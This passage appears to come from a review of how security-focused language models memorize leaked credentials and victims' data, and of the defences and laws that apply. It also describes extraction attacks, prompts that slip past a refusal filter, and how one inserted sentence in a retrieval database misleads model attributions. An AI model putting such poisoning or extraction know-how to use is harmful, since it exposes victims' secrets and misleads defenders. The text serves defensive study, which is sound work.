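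Kapelinski and Kreutz write that pseudonymization changed exposure by at most 5% in the large-batch and private runs, but their Llama scores don't fit this claim. Llama scored 3.20 bits after large-batch training on the original records, and no pseudonymized run of Llama or Qwen3 scored above 2.61. Pseudonymization therefore helped Llama, the only model that had clearly memorized something.

The models showed no clear sign of memorizing the substitutes. Exposure of the substitutes was between 0.88 and 1.63 bits in all 16 combinations of model and training method, on both sides of the 1.4 expected by chance, even after raw training, when the models had seen each substitute 30 times. A string of eight random characters is probably harder to learn than the last part of an address, as Yang and colleagues found when they compared keys with IP addresses in code. More training might change the result.

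The software replaced identifiers only in the fixed fields of each record. Kapelinski and Kreutz did not measure what remained in the free-text descriptions, so their result applies to structured scan records, not to written incident reports.

### The price in lost usefulness

The study can't show how much each defence reduces a model's usefulness, because none of the models became useful. Kapelinski and Kreutz asked each model to sort 600 unseen records into four severity levels and scored the answers with macro-F1, which balances false alarms against misses and averages the result over the levels. All 96 adapters scored between 0.19 and 0.28.

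The reported score for random guessing is about 0.20, but it would be about 0.25 on the test set, which has 150, 200, 150 and 100 records in the four levels. Always answering "medium" would have been right 33% of the time, while the best adapter was right 30% of the time. Differential privacy and pseudonymization made little difference to these scores, since the adapters had almost no skill at the task even without them.

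This weakens the memorization results too. Training for longer to get a useful model would involve more updates and could raise exposure above any value in the table. Kapelinski and Kreutz leave longer training and models of 7 billion parameters or more to future work, and nobody appears to have repeated their experiment at that size.

The Munich group's models did learn their tasks, so their results better show how much private training reduces performance. At ε = 6, the score for writing follow-up plans from hospital letters fell from 0.72 to 0.70, and accuracy in sorting financial documents fell from 0.87 to 0.75. The loss was largest on the smallest dataset, 2,553 pathology reports, which is about the size of the dataset in the Brazilian study. There, the score for extracting information fell from 0.86 to 0.55. The ordinarily trained model had not completed any name from those reports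 correctly under greedy decoding, so private training showed no benefit by that test.

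## What can be done after training, or instead of it?

Once a model is trained, it is too late to clean its training data or train it privately. An organisation that then finds a leak can filter the model's answers, try to remove the secret from the weights, or cancel the leaked credential. Alternatively, it can keep such strings out of the weights from the start and let the model look them up in a database.

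### A filter around the model

*CTIGuardian* takes its name from a filter that the Macquarie team built to stop the leaks it had measured. The filter uses a second language model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o mini or the open model Mistral-7B-Instruct. The team did not train this second model and only put a few worked examples into its instructions. It does two jobs:

1. As a classifier, it reads each prompt before the fine-tuned model does and refuses any that seem to seek sensitive data. The examples include plain requests, sentences that break off in the middle of an address, and requests with an academic pretext.
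2. As a redactor, it rewrites each answer without IP addresses, email addresses, domain names, port numbers or software versions. This second step is necessary because harmless prompts can also draw out sensitive strings.

With GPT-4o mini, average leakage across the five kinds of string fell by about 92% for the model trained on attack-group records and 94% for the one trained on technique sentences. With Mistral, it fell by about 73% and 71%. Both versions removed every IP address and email address that matched the training set. Most of the strings GPT-4o mini missed were port numbers and software versions, which a model can often guess anyway.

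To measure the classifier's mistakes, the team labelled 1,000 prompts from each dataset by hand.

| Filter model | Dataset | Harmless prompts refused | Sensitive prompts let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Attack-group records | 1.6% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | Technique sentences | 10.0% | 4.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Attack-group records | 3.6% | 20.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Technique sentences | 22.5% | 16.8% |

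These prompts were fragments of training text, not questions from working analysts, so the rate of false alarms in daily use could be quite different. On average, the filter adds 2.28 seconds to each answer with GPT-4o mini and 3.17 seconds with Mistral.

The team also tested Presidio, a free Microsoft tool that finds personal data with fixed patterns and a trained name detector. They added patterns for common forms of defanging, but Presidio still missed addresses with round or curly brackets around the dots. GPT-4o mini removed those addresses. They show this with one passage and do not count how many defanged addresses each tool missed. Presidio also replaces each string with a label such as "IP address", while CTIGuardian rewrites the sentence so that nothing seems to be missing.

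That rewriting is a drawback for defenders. The published passage lists several servers, email addresses and a domain that attackers used to steal data. The redacted version mentions only a server linked to a domain and "several IP addresses". The filter removes every indicator it detects, including those an analyst needs to block, and the output does not show that anything was removed. The team suggests that a later version could remove only memorized strings. A security team could also let through addresses that appear in its published feeds, if it has first checked those feeds for victims' addresses.

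Some filters instead compare each answer with a list of known secrets and block exact matches. They miss information that appears with different spelling or punctuation, in pieces, or as a description that identifies a machine without giving its address. The list is also another copy of the secrets, which the organisation must protect. The Macquarie team's leakage figures also count only exact matches, so they miss similar leaks.

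An output filter doesn't change the weights, so it protects a model only if people have to reach it through the organisation's own server. In the arrangement that Kapelinski and Kreutz studied, a response team gives its adapter to other organisations, which could run it without the filter. The more accurate version of the filter uses GPT-4o mini, which runs on OpenAI's servers, so every unredacted answer goes to another company. Mistral can run on the organisation's own machines, but it let more sensitive data through.

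### Removing a secret from the weights

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, without retraining it from scratch. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less probable. Applying it to a whole file containing a secret also damages the model's knowledge of the surrounding code.

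Chu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Scrub It Out!*, tried to avoid this damage in code models that had memorized keys, email addresses and similar strings. Their method, CodeEraser, minimises

−*L*(*s*) + 0.5 · *L*(*c*) + 0.1 · [*D*(*r*) − *D*(*s*)]

where *L* is the ordinary training loss, *s* the secrets, *c* the code around them and *r* unrelated code that the model should remember. *D* measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's. The formula makes the secrets less probable while keeping the surrounding code probable and the predictions on unrelated code stable.

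Removing 32 samples at a time from Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters reduced the share of tokens in the targeted strings that the model predicted correctly from 96% to 8%. The share of programming problems it solved at the first attempt hardly changed, going from 61.1% to 61.7%. With plain gradient ascent, the share of problems solved fell to 40.7%.

The method took about 47 seconds per sample on four graphics cards. That is quick for a few leaked keys, but a breach dump with a million passwords would take about a year and a half at that rate, even if the method still worked at that scale.

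Chu and colleagues count a secret as forgotten when the model predicts it no better than code it has never seen. This standard is too lenient for keys, because ordinary code is much easier to predict than random characters. One 350-million-parameter model met it while still predicting 45% of the tokens in its targeted strings. Some of those tokens may have been easy to predict, such as the fixed prefix of a key or the "gmail.com" in an address, but the test does not measure how much of the random part the model retained. An exposure score, which compares the key with similar keys, would be a better check.

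They also did not report whether the secrets stayed forgotten after further training. Security companies retrain often, and other studies suggest that retraining might bring the secrets back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) started with a Llama 2 model that had learned question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. The researchers made it forget ten of the authors, then trained it a little more on one of two harmless sets. One set had other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the names of different authors, in the same form as the questions the model had unlearned.

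The second set brought back more of the forgotten names with all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few updates on the second set brought names back, while many updates on the first set recovered none. This is probably because sentences with the same structure as the forgotten ones push the weights in nearly the same direction. Rewording the unwanted text in many ways before unlearning it made the names less likely to return.

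The result is worrying for security data because scan records, like the rows of a breach dump, differ mainly in the values they contain. If the finding carries over, a company that made a model unlearn one client's records and then fine-tuned it on next month's scans could cause it to recall some of those records, even if the new scans didn't include them.

The effects of newer unlearning methods last longer. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models treated with three common methods quickly recovered the forgotten text when trained on it again. The paper's own method resisted better, but not as well as retraining without the data. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model answered 3% of the forgotten questions correctly after further training on unrelated data. In a harsher test that retrained the model on some of the forgotten topics, accuracy on the others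 was 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. These experiments used invented biographies and factual questions, so it is unknown how well they predict whether a model would recover a random key.

Unlearning can also reveal what it was meant to hide. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) explains that stock refusals or unusually low probabilities can mark a text as removed. Anyone with the old and new versions of the model can compare them to look for the deleted data. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, 2025) found that this risk remains even when the developer retrains from scratch without the data. The risk is greatest for downloadable models, because the developer cannot recall the old copies.

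Most unlearning methods need a copy of the data to be removed, so a developer who wants a model to forget a stolen password, for example, must keep the password until the unlearning is done. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) points out this problem for deletion requests and proposes a method that avoids it.

### Cancelling the credential

Rotating a credential means replacing it with a new one and cancelling the old one. Cancelling the old credential makes every copy of it useless, including any in a model's weights. Rotation requires no access to the model and works even if nobody knows which models memorized the credential.

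Owners often fail to revoke leaked secrets. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, retests those that it found in public code and confirmed as working. According to its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), 64% of the secrets from 2022 and 77% of those from 2025 still worked in January 2026. The figure for the 2022 secrets had been nearly 70% a year earlier. At that pace, half of the remaining ones would still work about eight years later. A model released a year after its developers collected the data could therefore contain many keys that still work, though most key-like strings in web data never worked.

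Warning website owners about exposed keys helps, but slowly. Demir and colleagues reported keys to the owners and kept checking whether they worked. The number that still worked had fallen by 26% after two weeks and by 44% after 172 days. During that time, some keys that owners had removed from their websites reappeared, probably by accident. Owners cancelled 55% of the Amazon keys, but only one of the Telegram tokens.

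GitGuardian blames the difficulty of replacing a key that a company has copied into many systems. Changing the key may break some of them, so doing nothing is safest in the short term. Companies also tend to deal first with keys that a scanner can confirm as working, but GitGuardian estimates that 46% of critical secrets have no automatic test.

Reporting a leaked credential to its issuer can work better than reporting it to its owner. In joint research with Google, GitGuardian examined a million leaked private keys and found that some belonged to certificates, which prove a website's identity to browsers. The researchers sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations, and fewer than 10% of the emails got a reply. They then contacted the authorities that had issued the certificates, and all the affected certificates were cancelled. A developer who finds live keys in a training set should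 therefore report them to the services that issued them as well as to their owners.

| Leaked item | Can anyone make it useless? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| API key or session token | Yes, the owner or the issuing service | Whatever a thief has already copied |
| Password | Yes, on each account that uses it | Other accounts with the same password, and a hint about how the person chooses new ones |
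| Server's address or machine name | Sometimes, at the cost of reconfiguring the network | A record of how the network was arranged |
| Name, date of birth or passport scan | No, though a new passport has a new number | The personal details |
| Private document | No | Its contents |

Rotation is therefore the best remedy for the strings that give direct access, but it does not help people whose files and browsing history have leaked in an infostealer log. Defenders also cannot rotate the tokens inside malware, because criminals own them, but Telegram or the hosting company could cancel them.

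### Looking indicators up

With retrieval, a model searches a database for relevant text and reads it before answering. *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026) describes a simple version in which software splits reports into overlapping chunks of 600 words and turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software converts the user's question in the same way, then gives the model the eight chunks whose numbers are most similar to the question's. This works well when one passage contains the answer, but poorly when the answer depends on linking facts from several passages, for example when the user asks which of an attacker's domains share a server with an earlier phishing campaign.

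The main advantage of keeping indicators in a database is that an operator can delete a stale address immediately, without retraining the model. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *CTIConnect* that threat information changes too fast for any retraining schedule to keep up.

Models also recall this kind of information badly. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, gave three leading models of 2024 the name and description of an attack group and asked which vulnerabilities it had exploited. The models named between 6% and 17% of them. After fine-tuning on examples about some groups, two of the three models named none of the right vulnerabilities for other groups. One of these two, GPT-4o, was still highly confident in its wrong answers.

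Fine-tuning may still be able to store such facts. The researchers trained and tested on different groups, so fine-tuning could teach the models what an answer looks like but not the answers themselves. A company that fine-tunes on its reports and then asks about them might get better recall, along with the memorization that makes the model risky.

Cheng and colleagues compared memory with retrieval in ten models, using questions about threat reports and public catalogues of vulnerabilities and attack methods. The table gives average scores. "Tailored search" means a method designed for the task, such as one that first rewrites the question in the catalogue's terms.

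| Task | From memory | Simple search | Tailored search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking an entry in one catalogue to its match in another | 4.5% | 65% | 97% |
| Matching a report passage to catalogue entries | 49% | 54% | 59% |
| Combining several reports | Not tested | 48% | 55% |

On the linking tasks, no model scored above 26% from memory. With tailored search, even Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored between 84% and 93%. The comparison favours retrieval because the database contained the entries that the questions were about, but a security team can also put its own indicators in a searchable database. An organisation could run a small model with such a database on its own machines, without training the model on any sensitive records.

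Poor retrieval can make a good model worse. When GPT-5 had to identify the attack techniques in a passage, it scored 83% from memory, 74% with simple search and 90% with tailored search. Simple search brought up techniques that did not apply, and the model included some of them in its answer.

### Invented and misplaced indicators

Models can still give wrong indicators when the text is in front of them. In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6.1-Sol, one of OpenAI's leading models, on the reports that Mezzi and colleagues had used. They had to extract the attack group, the vulnerabilities it exploited and its techniques. The models found most of the right answers but added so many others that only 3% to 34% of what they extracted matched the answer key. One model listed an average of 15 vulnerabilities per report, although the key never had more than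 two.

Qian had two other language models label a sample of the extracted items, and estimated that 66% of the extra items were background mentions, such as a vulnerability from an older attack. Another 20% were relevant to the attack but missing from the answer key, which suggests that the problem is somewhat smaller than the low scores imply. Only 1.2% had no support in the report.

Invented addresses are more common when the text is hard to read or incomplete. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026) tested how well five models find IP addresses in disguised code. Gemini gave an address that was not in the code in 4.8% of its answers, two other models did so in under 0.25%, and the remaining two did so in none. Over 95% of the invented addresses were a single address from a range reserved for private networks.

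In *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), models wrote rules for detecting network attacks. Nearly all the models put unrelated addresses or vulnerabilities in fewer than 10% of their rules, but the share rose quickly when the prompt included exploit code. Most of the errors were IP addresses, which the researchers think is because rules published on the web contain many of them.

A simple program can catch invented indicators by checking that each indicator in an answer also appears in the retrieved text, but it can't tell whether the model has understood the text. In an example from *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), a model reported a commit ID, which labels a saved version of code, as the hash of a malicious file. Both can be strings of 40 hexadecimal characters, and this one was in the source, so the check would have passed it.

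Retrieval does make such mistakes easier to trace. In an example from *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 identified an infected computer by its address and listed the four files that supported the answer. An analyst can open those files, but has no source to check when an address comes from a model's weights.

### Protecting the database

Retrieval stores the secrets in a database instead of the model's weights, and that database needs protection. A thief who copies it gets every record in full, while the extraction studies recovered only a fraction of the models' training data. The embeddings used for search need the same protection as the text because they encode its content. The logs of questions and answers need it too, and they also show what an organisation is investigating.

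The advantage of a database is that it can give users different access, whereas a model's weights are the same for everyone who queries it. Each chunk can carry the name of its contributor and its Traffic Light Protocol label, and the software can search only the chunks that a user may see. The software has to check permissions before the search, since a model may repeat anything it has read, even if its instructions forbid it. Searching everything and relying on the model to withhold restricted material has the same problem as relying on an output filter.

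Credentials should stay out of the retrieval database, because retrieval is designed to reproduce its sources accurately and an analyst rarely needs a victim's working password to understand an attack. A scrubber that runs before training can also run before indexing. Its mistakes are easier to fix there, because deleting a record from the database and its backups removes it without retraining.

Retrieval does not remove what the model learned in pretraining, and fine-tuning can still add to it. A company that wants to fine-tune a model to read its reports could include the answer to each training example in the input, since Schwarzschild and colleagues found that models trained this way memorized very little.

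Contributors can also add false information to a shared database. Qian took 45 cases in which a model was confident of its answer and added one sentence with a false attribution to each report. The models changed their answer in at least 43 cases. When an added sentence mentioned a made-up vulnerability but was marked as unrelated to the attack, the models still linked the vulnerability to the attack in up to 27% of cases. An attacker who could add one document to the database might therefore get an innocent company's address onto a block list without knowing anything about the model.

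## Is it lawful to hold leaked credentials and stolen data for training?

An organisation has to obtain and keep stolen data before it can train a model on it or put it in a search database. In the United States, Britain and Germany, whether this is a crime depends mostly on why the organisation holds the data, so a security company that collects passwords to warn their owners usually runs little risk of prosecution. It is less clear how these laws apply to training, because lawmakers wrote them with thieves and fraudsters in mind and no court appears to have applied them to a language model. Data protection law, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adds duties that apply even when nobody has committed a crime.

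These are the main offences that someone holding stolen data might commit:

| Offence | What it covers | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| US, access device fraud (18 U.S.C. § 1029) | Possessing 15 or more stolen, expired or cancelled account codes | Intent to defraud |
| US, password trafficking (18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(6)) | Passing on passwords, or obtaining them in order to pass them on | Intent to defraud |
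| US, theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832) | Buying, receiving or possessing a trade secret, knowing that someone stole it | Intent to benefit someone other than the owner, and to injure the owner or knowing that this will happen |
| UK, Data Protection Act 2018, section 170 | Obtaining, disclosing or keeping personal data without the controller's consent | Knowledge or recklessness |
| UK, Computer Misuse Act 1990, section 3A | Obtaining or supplying a program or data for use in hacking | Intent that someone will use it for hacking or, for a supplier, belief that this is likely |
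| Germany, Criminal Code, section 202d | Obtaining or passing on stolen data that is not generally accessible | Intent to enrich someone or to harm someone |

### Reading, buying and testing under US law

The Department of Justice's *Legal Considerations when Gathering Online Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2020) gives the most detailed official advice. It was written for private security staff who monitor the forums where criminals trade stolen data. It covers only federal criminal law and does not bind the courts.

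The department sees "practically no risk" for someone who reads and copies messages posted openly on such a forum, even under an invented name. Breaking in through a software flaw or with a stolen login could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. Taking part is also risky, since some forums ask newcomers to prove themselves by supplying malware or stolen personal information.

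Prosecutors have rarely charged a company for buying back its own stolen data. Knowingly buying someone else's data without permission is more likely to attract an investigation. If a purchase unexpectedly includes other victims' data, the department advises the buyer to set that data aside at once, stop reading or using it, and contact the police or the owner. Training uses the data, so a developer who trained on the whole purchase would go against this advice. The large collections that Hunt analysed combine logins for many websites, so almost everything in them belongs to someone other than the buyer.

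Buying stolen data can also violate US sanctions, which forbid payments to certain people and groups. The Treasury can fine a buyer who did not know that the seller was sanctioned, and this risk is hard to rule out because sellers on criminal markets hide their identities. A company that downloads a free leak doesn't face this risk.

Intent is the main difference between a security company and a criminal under the US access device law, because almost any breach dump exceeds the law's threshold of 15 logins. The law's definition of an unauthorised access device includes expired and cancelled codes, so a developer could not escape the offence just by showing that the passwords no longer worked. Because investigators may be unable to tell a researcher from a criminal at first, the US Department of Justice recommends written rules for staff and records of what they collected and why. For a training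 set, that would mean recording where each file came from.

Trade secrets need more caution, because a company can commit trade secret theft without defrauding anyone. A developer who knowingly trained a commercial model on a victim's stolen designs would be using them for its own benefit, but prosecutors would also have to show that it intended to injure the owner or knew that the training would do so. The owner could sue even if prosecutors declined the case.

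Trying a credential, as Leon and Demir and colleagues did with API keys, is legally riskier than holding it. The Justice Department warns that logging in to a forum with stolen credentials could violate the hacking law, and the same reasoning could extend to a key found on a website. Since 2022 its policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under that law, but the owner can still sue. A developer who only wants to clean a training set can avoid this risk by deleting every candidate key without testing any.

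### Britain and Germany

Section 170 of Britain's Data Protection Act is the broadest offence in the table. It covers keeping personal data without the controller's consent, and recklessness is enough. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how the data is used. This is normally the company the data was stolen from, and it will rarely have consented to anyone else training on it.

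A defendant has a defence under the Act if they prove that obtaining or keeping the data was necessary for preventing or detecting crime, or was justified in the public interest. They can also rely on a reasonable belief that the controller would have agreed if it had known. Another defence covers people who act with a view to publishing journalism or academic work and reasonably believe they are acting in the public interest.

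A company that searches a breach dump for its customers' accounts has a good case on necessity. Training on the unredacted dump is harder to defend, because the company would have to explain why a scrubbed or synthetic copy would not have worked. Kapelinski and Kreutz used a synthetic replica of scan records for a similar reason, but their models were never useful enough to show that the replica was an adequate substitute. The penalty is a fine. In England and Wales, only the data protection regulator, or someone with the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, can prosecute.

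The Computer Misuse Act is more lenient towards people who merely hold passwords. Section 3A covers data as well as programs that could be used for hacking, but someone who obtains passwords commits the offence only if they intend them to be used that way. Logging in with a stranger's password breaks section 1, which has no public interest defence, though security companies have campaigned for one for years. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the government was considering a defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, subject to safeguards. Such a defence would help people who test systems but make little difference to people who train on stolen data, because section 170 is in a separate law, the Data Protection Act.

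Germany's offence of handling stolen data carries up to three years in prison. It applies only to data that is not generally accessible, so it probably covers infostealer logs sold to a few customers but not a leak that anyone can download. The offender must also intend to enrich or harm someone. A company that buys logs to sell a better product at least arguably intends to enrich itself.

Section 202d exempts acts that serve exclusively to fulfil lawful official or professional duties. It lists as examples officials collecting evidence for tax or criminal proceedings and journalists evaluating or publishing material. The list is open, so the exemption could also cover a security analyst contracted to find a client's stolen passwords. But if a company uses the same logs both to warn its clients and to train a model it sells to others, the training may fall outside the exemption because of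 the word "exclusively".

### The US information-sharing act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages US companies to share threat data with each other and the government. According to *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, the Act's protections include limits on liability for sharing, exemption from freedom of information requests, and safeguards against losing legal privilege.

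The Act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators", which it defines as information necessary to describe or identify a threat. An attacker's server address qualifies, as does a description of what the attackers stole, but the stolen passwords themselves do not obviously qualify. A company therefore can't assume that the Act covers sending a breach dump to its partners.

Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat. It can do this by reviewing the indicator or by using software set up for the purpose. In 2016 guidance, the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice gave the example of a phishing email, in which the sender's address is related to the threat but the recipients' names and addresses usually are not.

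This duty covers only personal information that the company knows is there when it shares the indicator, and the Act sets no accuracy standard for the software. The Act therefore requires much less scrubbing than is needed to keep a model from memorizing victims' details. The result is also odd if the Act treats sharing a fine-tuned model, instead of a list of addresses, as sharing indicators, which is untested. A company that had found victims' names in an extraction test would have to remove them, while one that had never tested its model might have no such duty because it might not know of any.

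As of early December 2026, the Act is in force but due to expire on 11 December, a date set by a spending bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). It lapsed on 30 September 2025 and was extended on 12 November until 30 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*). It then lapsed again briefly, until the president signed another extension on 3 February (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*).

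Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections in the cyber threat-sharing law through 2035, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the delay to Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law. He insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

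Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Allowed to Sunset* explains that companies may still share information after the Act's lapse, but without its protections. The Act continues to cover information that companies shared before the lapse. A training set built up over 2025 and 2026 may therefore contain both protected and unprotected material, depending on when each report arrived.

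### May a recipient train on restricted reports?

Many threat reports carry a Traffic Light Protocol label. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) maintains the standard. The current version came out in August 2022, according to the *TLP 2.0 User Guide* (2023) from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The table's first two columns summarise FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, and the third is an interpretation of what each label would mean for a model that can repeat its training data.

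| Label | Who may receive the report | Who could use a model trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| RED | The individual recipients only | The same individuals |
| AMBER | People who need to know in the recipient's organisation and among its clients | The same people, so probably not all staff |
| AMBER+STRICT | People who need to know in the recipient's organisation | The same people, and no clients |
| GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | Members of the community, but not the public |
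| CLEAR | Anyone, subject to copyright | Anyone |

The standard does not mention AI or training. It governs who may receive information, and FIRST states that the protocol "was not designed to handle licensing terms". On that reading, a security team that trains a model on AMBER reports for its own analysts does not break the rules, since the analysts could already read the information in its output. FIRST has added use cases to its documentation, and a recipient should check them for newer advice.

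This argument depends on keeping the model within the original audience, which is difficult. Anyone who can query the model can try to extract any report it was trained on, so if the reports carry different labels, the organisation has to handle the model under the strictest one. Sending reports to an outside company for fine-tuning is also a disclosure. FIRST defines clients as those who receive security services from the organisation, so a company that sells AI services to it is not a client.

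The protocol lets a publisher who objects to training add a restriction, and recipients must follow it. A short note such as "not for model training" would remove most of the doubt. FIRST's *Information Exchange Policy 2.0 Framework Definition* (2019) is a separate framework for telling recipients how they may use intelligence, as well as who may see it.

The law mostly does not set consequences for breaking a Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label. The White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024) describes the protocol as "not legally binding", although federal agencies follow it. A talk listed in FIRST's *Webinars and Online Training* criticises the protocol for lacking any process for holding violators to account.

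Membership rules and contracts can make Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) labels binding. FS-ISAC, the sharing body for banks, has written the labels into its operating rules, according to its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations*. REN-ISAC's *Information Sharing Policy*, from the equivalent body for universities, lets members share the most sensitive category of material only for a specific protective action, and not for "general purpose situational awareness or enrichment". Training a general security model on that material would be hard to reconcile with this rule.

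In the United States, the 2015 Act may also make a restriction legally binding. Companies that receive indicators under the Act must comply with lawful limits the sender places on sharing or using them. A ban on training looks like a limit on use, but the Act would make it binding only for indicators shared under the Act, not for everything in a report.

Commercial feeds and platforms set their own terms. Recorded Future's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) with TLP Restrictions* describes how the company passes on only those indicators from a US government programme that carry the two least restrictive labels, with conditions on further sharing. VirusTotal bars commercial products from using its free public interface. Breaking such terms is normally grounds for a civil claim or a cancelled account, not a criminal case. Because a model keeps memorized data after the feed stops, a developer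 should check the terms for clauses on derived products, machine learning and storage after the subscription ends.

### The Black Basta chats

Several of these rules apply at once to the leaked messages of a ransomware gang. Such gangs break into organisations, steal or lock their files and demand payment. SecurityWeek's *Black Basta Leak Offers Glimpse Into Group's Inner Workings* reports that on 11 February 2025 someone using the name ExploitWhispers published a 47-megabyte file containing about a year of internal messages from one gang, Black Basta.

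Within days of the leak becoming widely known, the security company Hudson Rock released BlackBastaGPT, a chatbot that answers questions about the messages. Building it probably involved no training in the technical sense. heise's *Insights into the ransomware business* reports that the bot runs inside ChatGPT and requires an OpenAI login, and Gal's *Hudson Rock Drops BlackBastaGPT*, the company's announcement, says it "pulls straight from the data". Cybersecurity News' *BlackBastaGPT* nevertheless describes the bot as "trained on" the leak, and heise also uses the word.

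That description fits a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that users can set up with their own instructions and files. OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* explains that a custom GPT consults uploaded files during a conversation. Each file can be up to 512 megabytes, so the whole leak would fit in one. Gal's announcement does not give the technical details, so this is an inference.

The number of messages in the dataset is also doubtful. Gal gives it as a million, while *Black Basta exposed* (Dissent, 2025) quotes a count of 197,000 from the security company Intel 471. The lower count is much more plausible because the data takes up only 47 megabytes. A million messages would average 47 bytes each, including the time and the sender's name, while 197,000 would average about 240 bytes.

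The messages contain victims' secrets as well as the gang's. SpyCloud's *Exposed Credentials & Ransomware Operations*, based on about 180,000 of them, found logins and infostealer logs members had shared with one another. Getvisibility's *Insights from the Black Basta leak* (2025), a user's account of exploring the chats with BlackBastaGPT, describes lists of stolen accounts and the names of victims' personnel and finance folders. It is unclear whether the bot supplied these details or the user took them from the raw file.

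If a company fine-tuned a model on the file and sold access to it, downloading the file would create little risk in the United States, because ExploitWhispers posted it openly and the company did not pay a criminal for it. Germany's offence probably would not apply, because the data was generally accessible. Britain's section 170 has no exception for data that is already public, so the company would need a defence there for obtaining and keeping the victims' details.

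Preventing crime is a strong defence for reading the chats but a weaker one for training on them. SpyCloud learned how the gang used stolen passwords to attack companies' internet-facing equipment without training a model. It split the messages into one-day blocks and had an existing language model summarise each one. A court could reasonably ask what the company needed from fine-tuning that this method could not provide. After SpyCloud's report, the company also could not claim to be unaware of the logins. Removing them and the victims' files before training would put it in a much better position, and would take away little that the model needs to learn how the gang worked.

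A sharing label on a later report would not settle whether the stolen data behind it can lawfully be held for training. Health-ISAC, the health sector's information-sharing body, drew on analysis done with BlackBastaGPT for its bulletin *Inside Black Basta* (2025), which it labelled WHITE, an outdated name for CLEAR. That label records the sender's permission to share the bulletin, and the victims whose data the gang stole had no say in it.

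The least settled question is whether a model that has memorized a password counts as a copy of it. If it does, selling access to the model could count as passing on stolen data. The US password offence would still require intent to defraud. In Britain, a supplier commits the hacking-tool offence if it believes customers are likely to use the product for hacking. A company that had seen its model output working logins and released it anyway would be at greater legal risk than one that had removed them.

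In copyright cases, courts have begun to consider what a model contains. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorized. A week earlier, the English High Court ruled that an image model from Stability AI was not an infringing copy of its training pictures, because it did not store them. The two rulings concerned different kinds of model and different evidence of memorization, and neither decides how a criminal court would treat a memorized password. They suggest that the result of an extraction test could matter as much in court as the contents of the training set.

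## What does data protection law require of the training set and the model?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable living person, including a criminal, and applies as soon as a company stores that information. The company needs a legal basis for each use, must tell the people concerned unless an exception applies, and may have to delete their data. It is fairly clear how these rules apply to a training set, but less clear how they apply to a trained model, because European regulators have disagreed about whether the weights contain personal data.

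### Which strings are personal data?

A named person's email address and password are clearly personal data. The hash of a malicious file and data about a company's mail server normally are not, because they relate to a program and a company rather than a person. IP addresses are harder to classify because they identify a machine, and only some organisations can connect the machine to a person.

The leading case is *Breyer*, in which a German politician sued to stop federal websites from recording visitors' IP addresses. According to its press release, *The operator of a website may have a legitimate interest* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a visitor's changing IP address is personal data for the website operator if the operator has legal means of identifying the visitor with the internet provider's help. In Germany such means seemed to exist particularly for cyberattacks, when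 the operator can ask the authorities to obtain the name.

On this reasoning, an attacker's IP address is more clearly personal data than an ordinary visitor's, because an attack gives the victim grounds to go to the police. The police may trace the address to a false name, a company or a hijacked home router. In the last case, the data is about the router's innocent owner.

In September 2025 the Court applied similar reasoning to pseudonyms in *EDPS v SRB* (2025). An EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, had collected comments from the shareholders of a failed bank. It replaced their names with codes, kept the key, and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. The Court held that the comments were still personal data for the agency, but might not be for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters in another way, such as by checking the comments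 against other data. The Court did not decide whether Deloitte could do either.

A plain hash of an email address would usually fail this test when a security company holds it, because the company could hash every address in its breach dumps and look for a match. An HMAC pseudonym is much safer if someone else holds the key. The table applies both rulings to typical strings.

| String | Who could link it to a person | Is it probably personal data? |
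|---|---|---|
| Address of an attacker's rented server | The hosting company | Yes, for a victim who can have the renter identified, if the renter is a person |
| Address of a hijacked home router | The internet provider | Yes, and it concerns an innocent subscriber |
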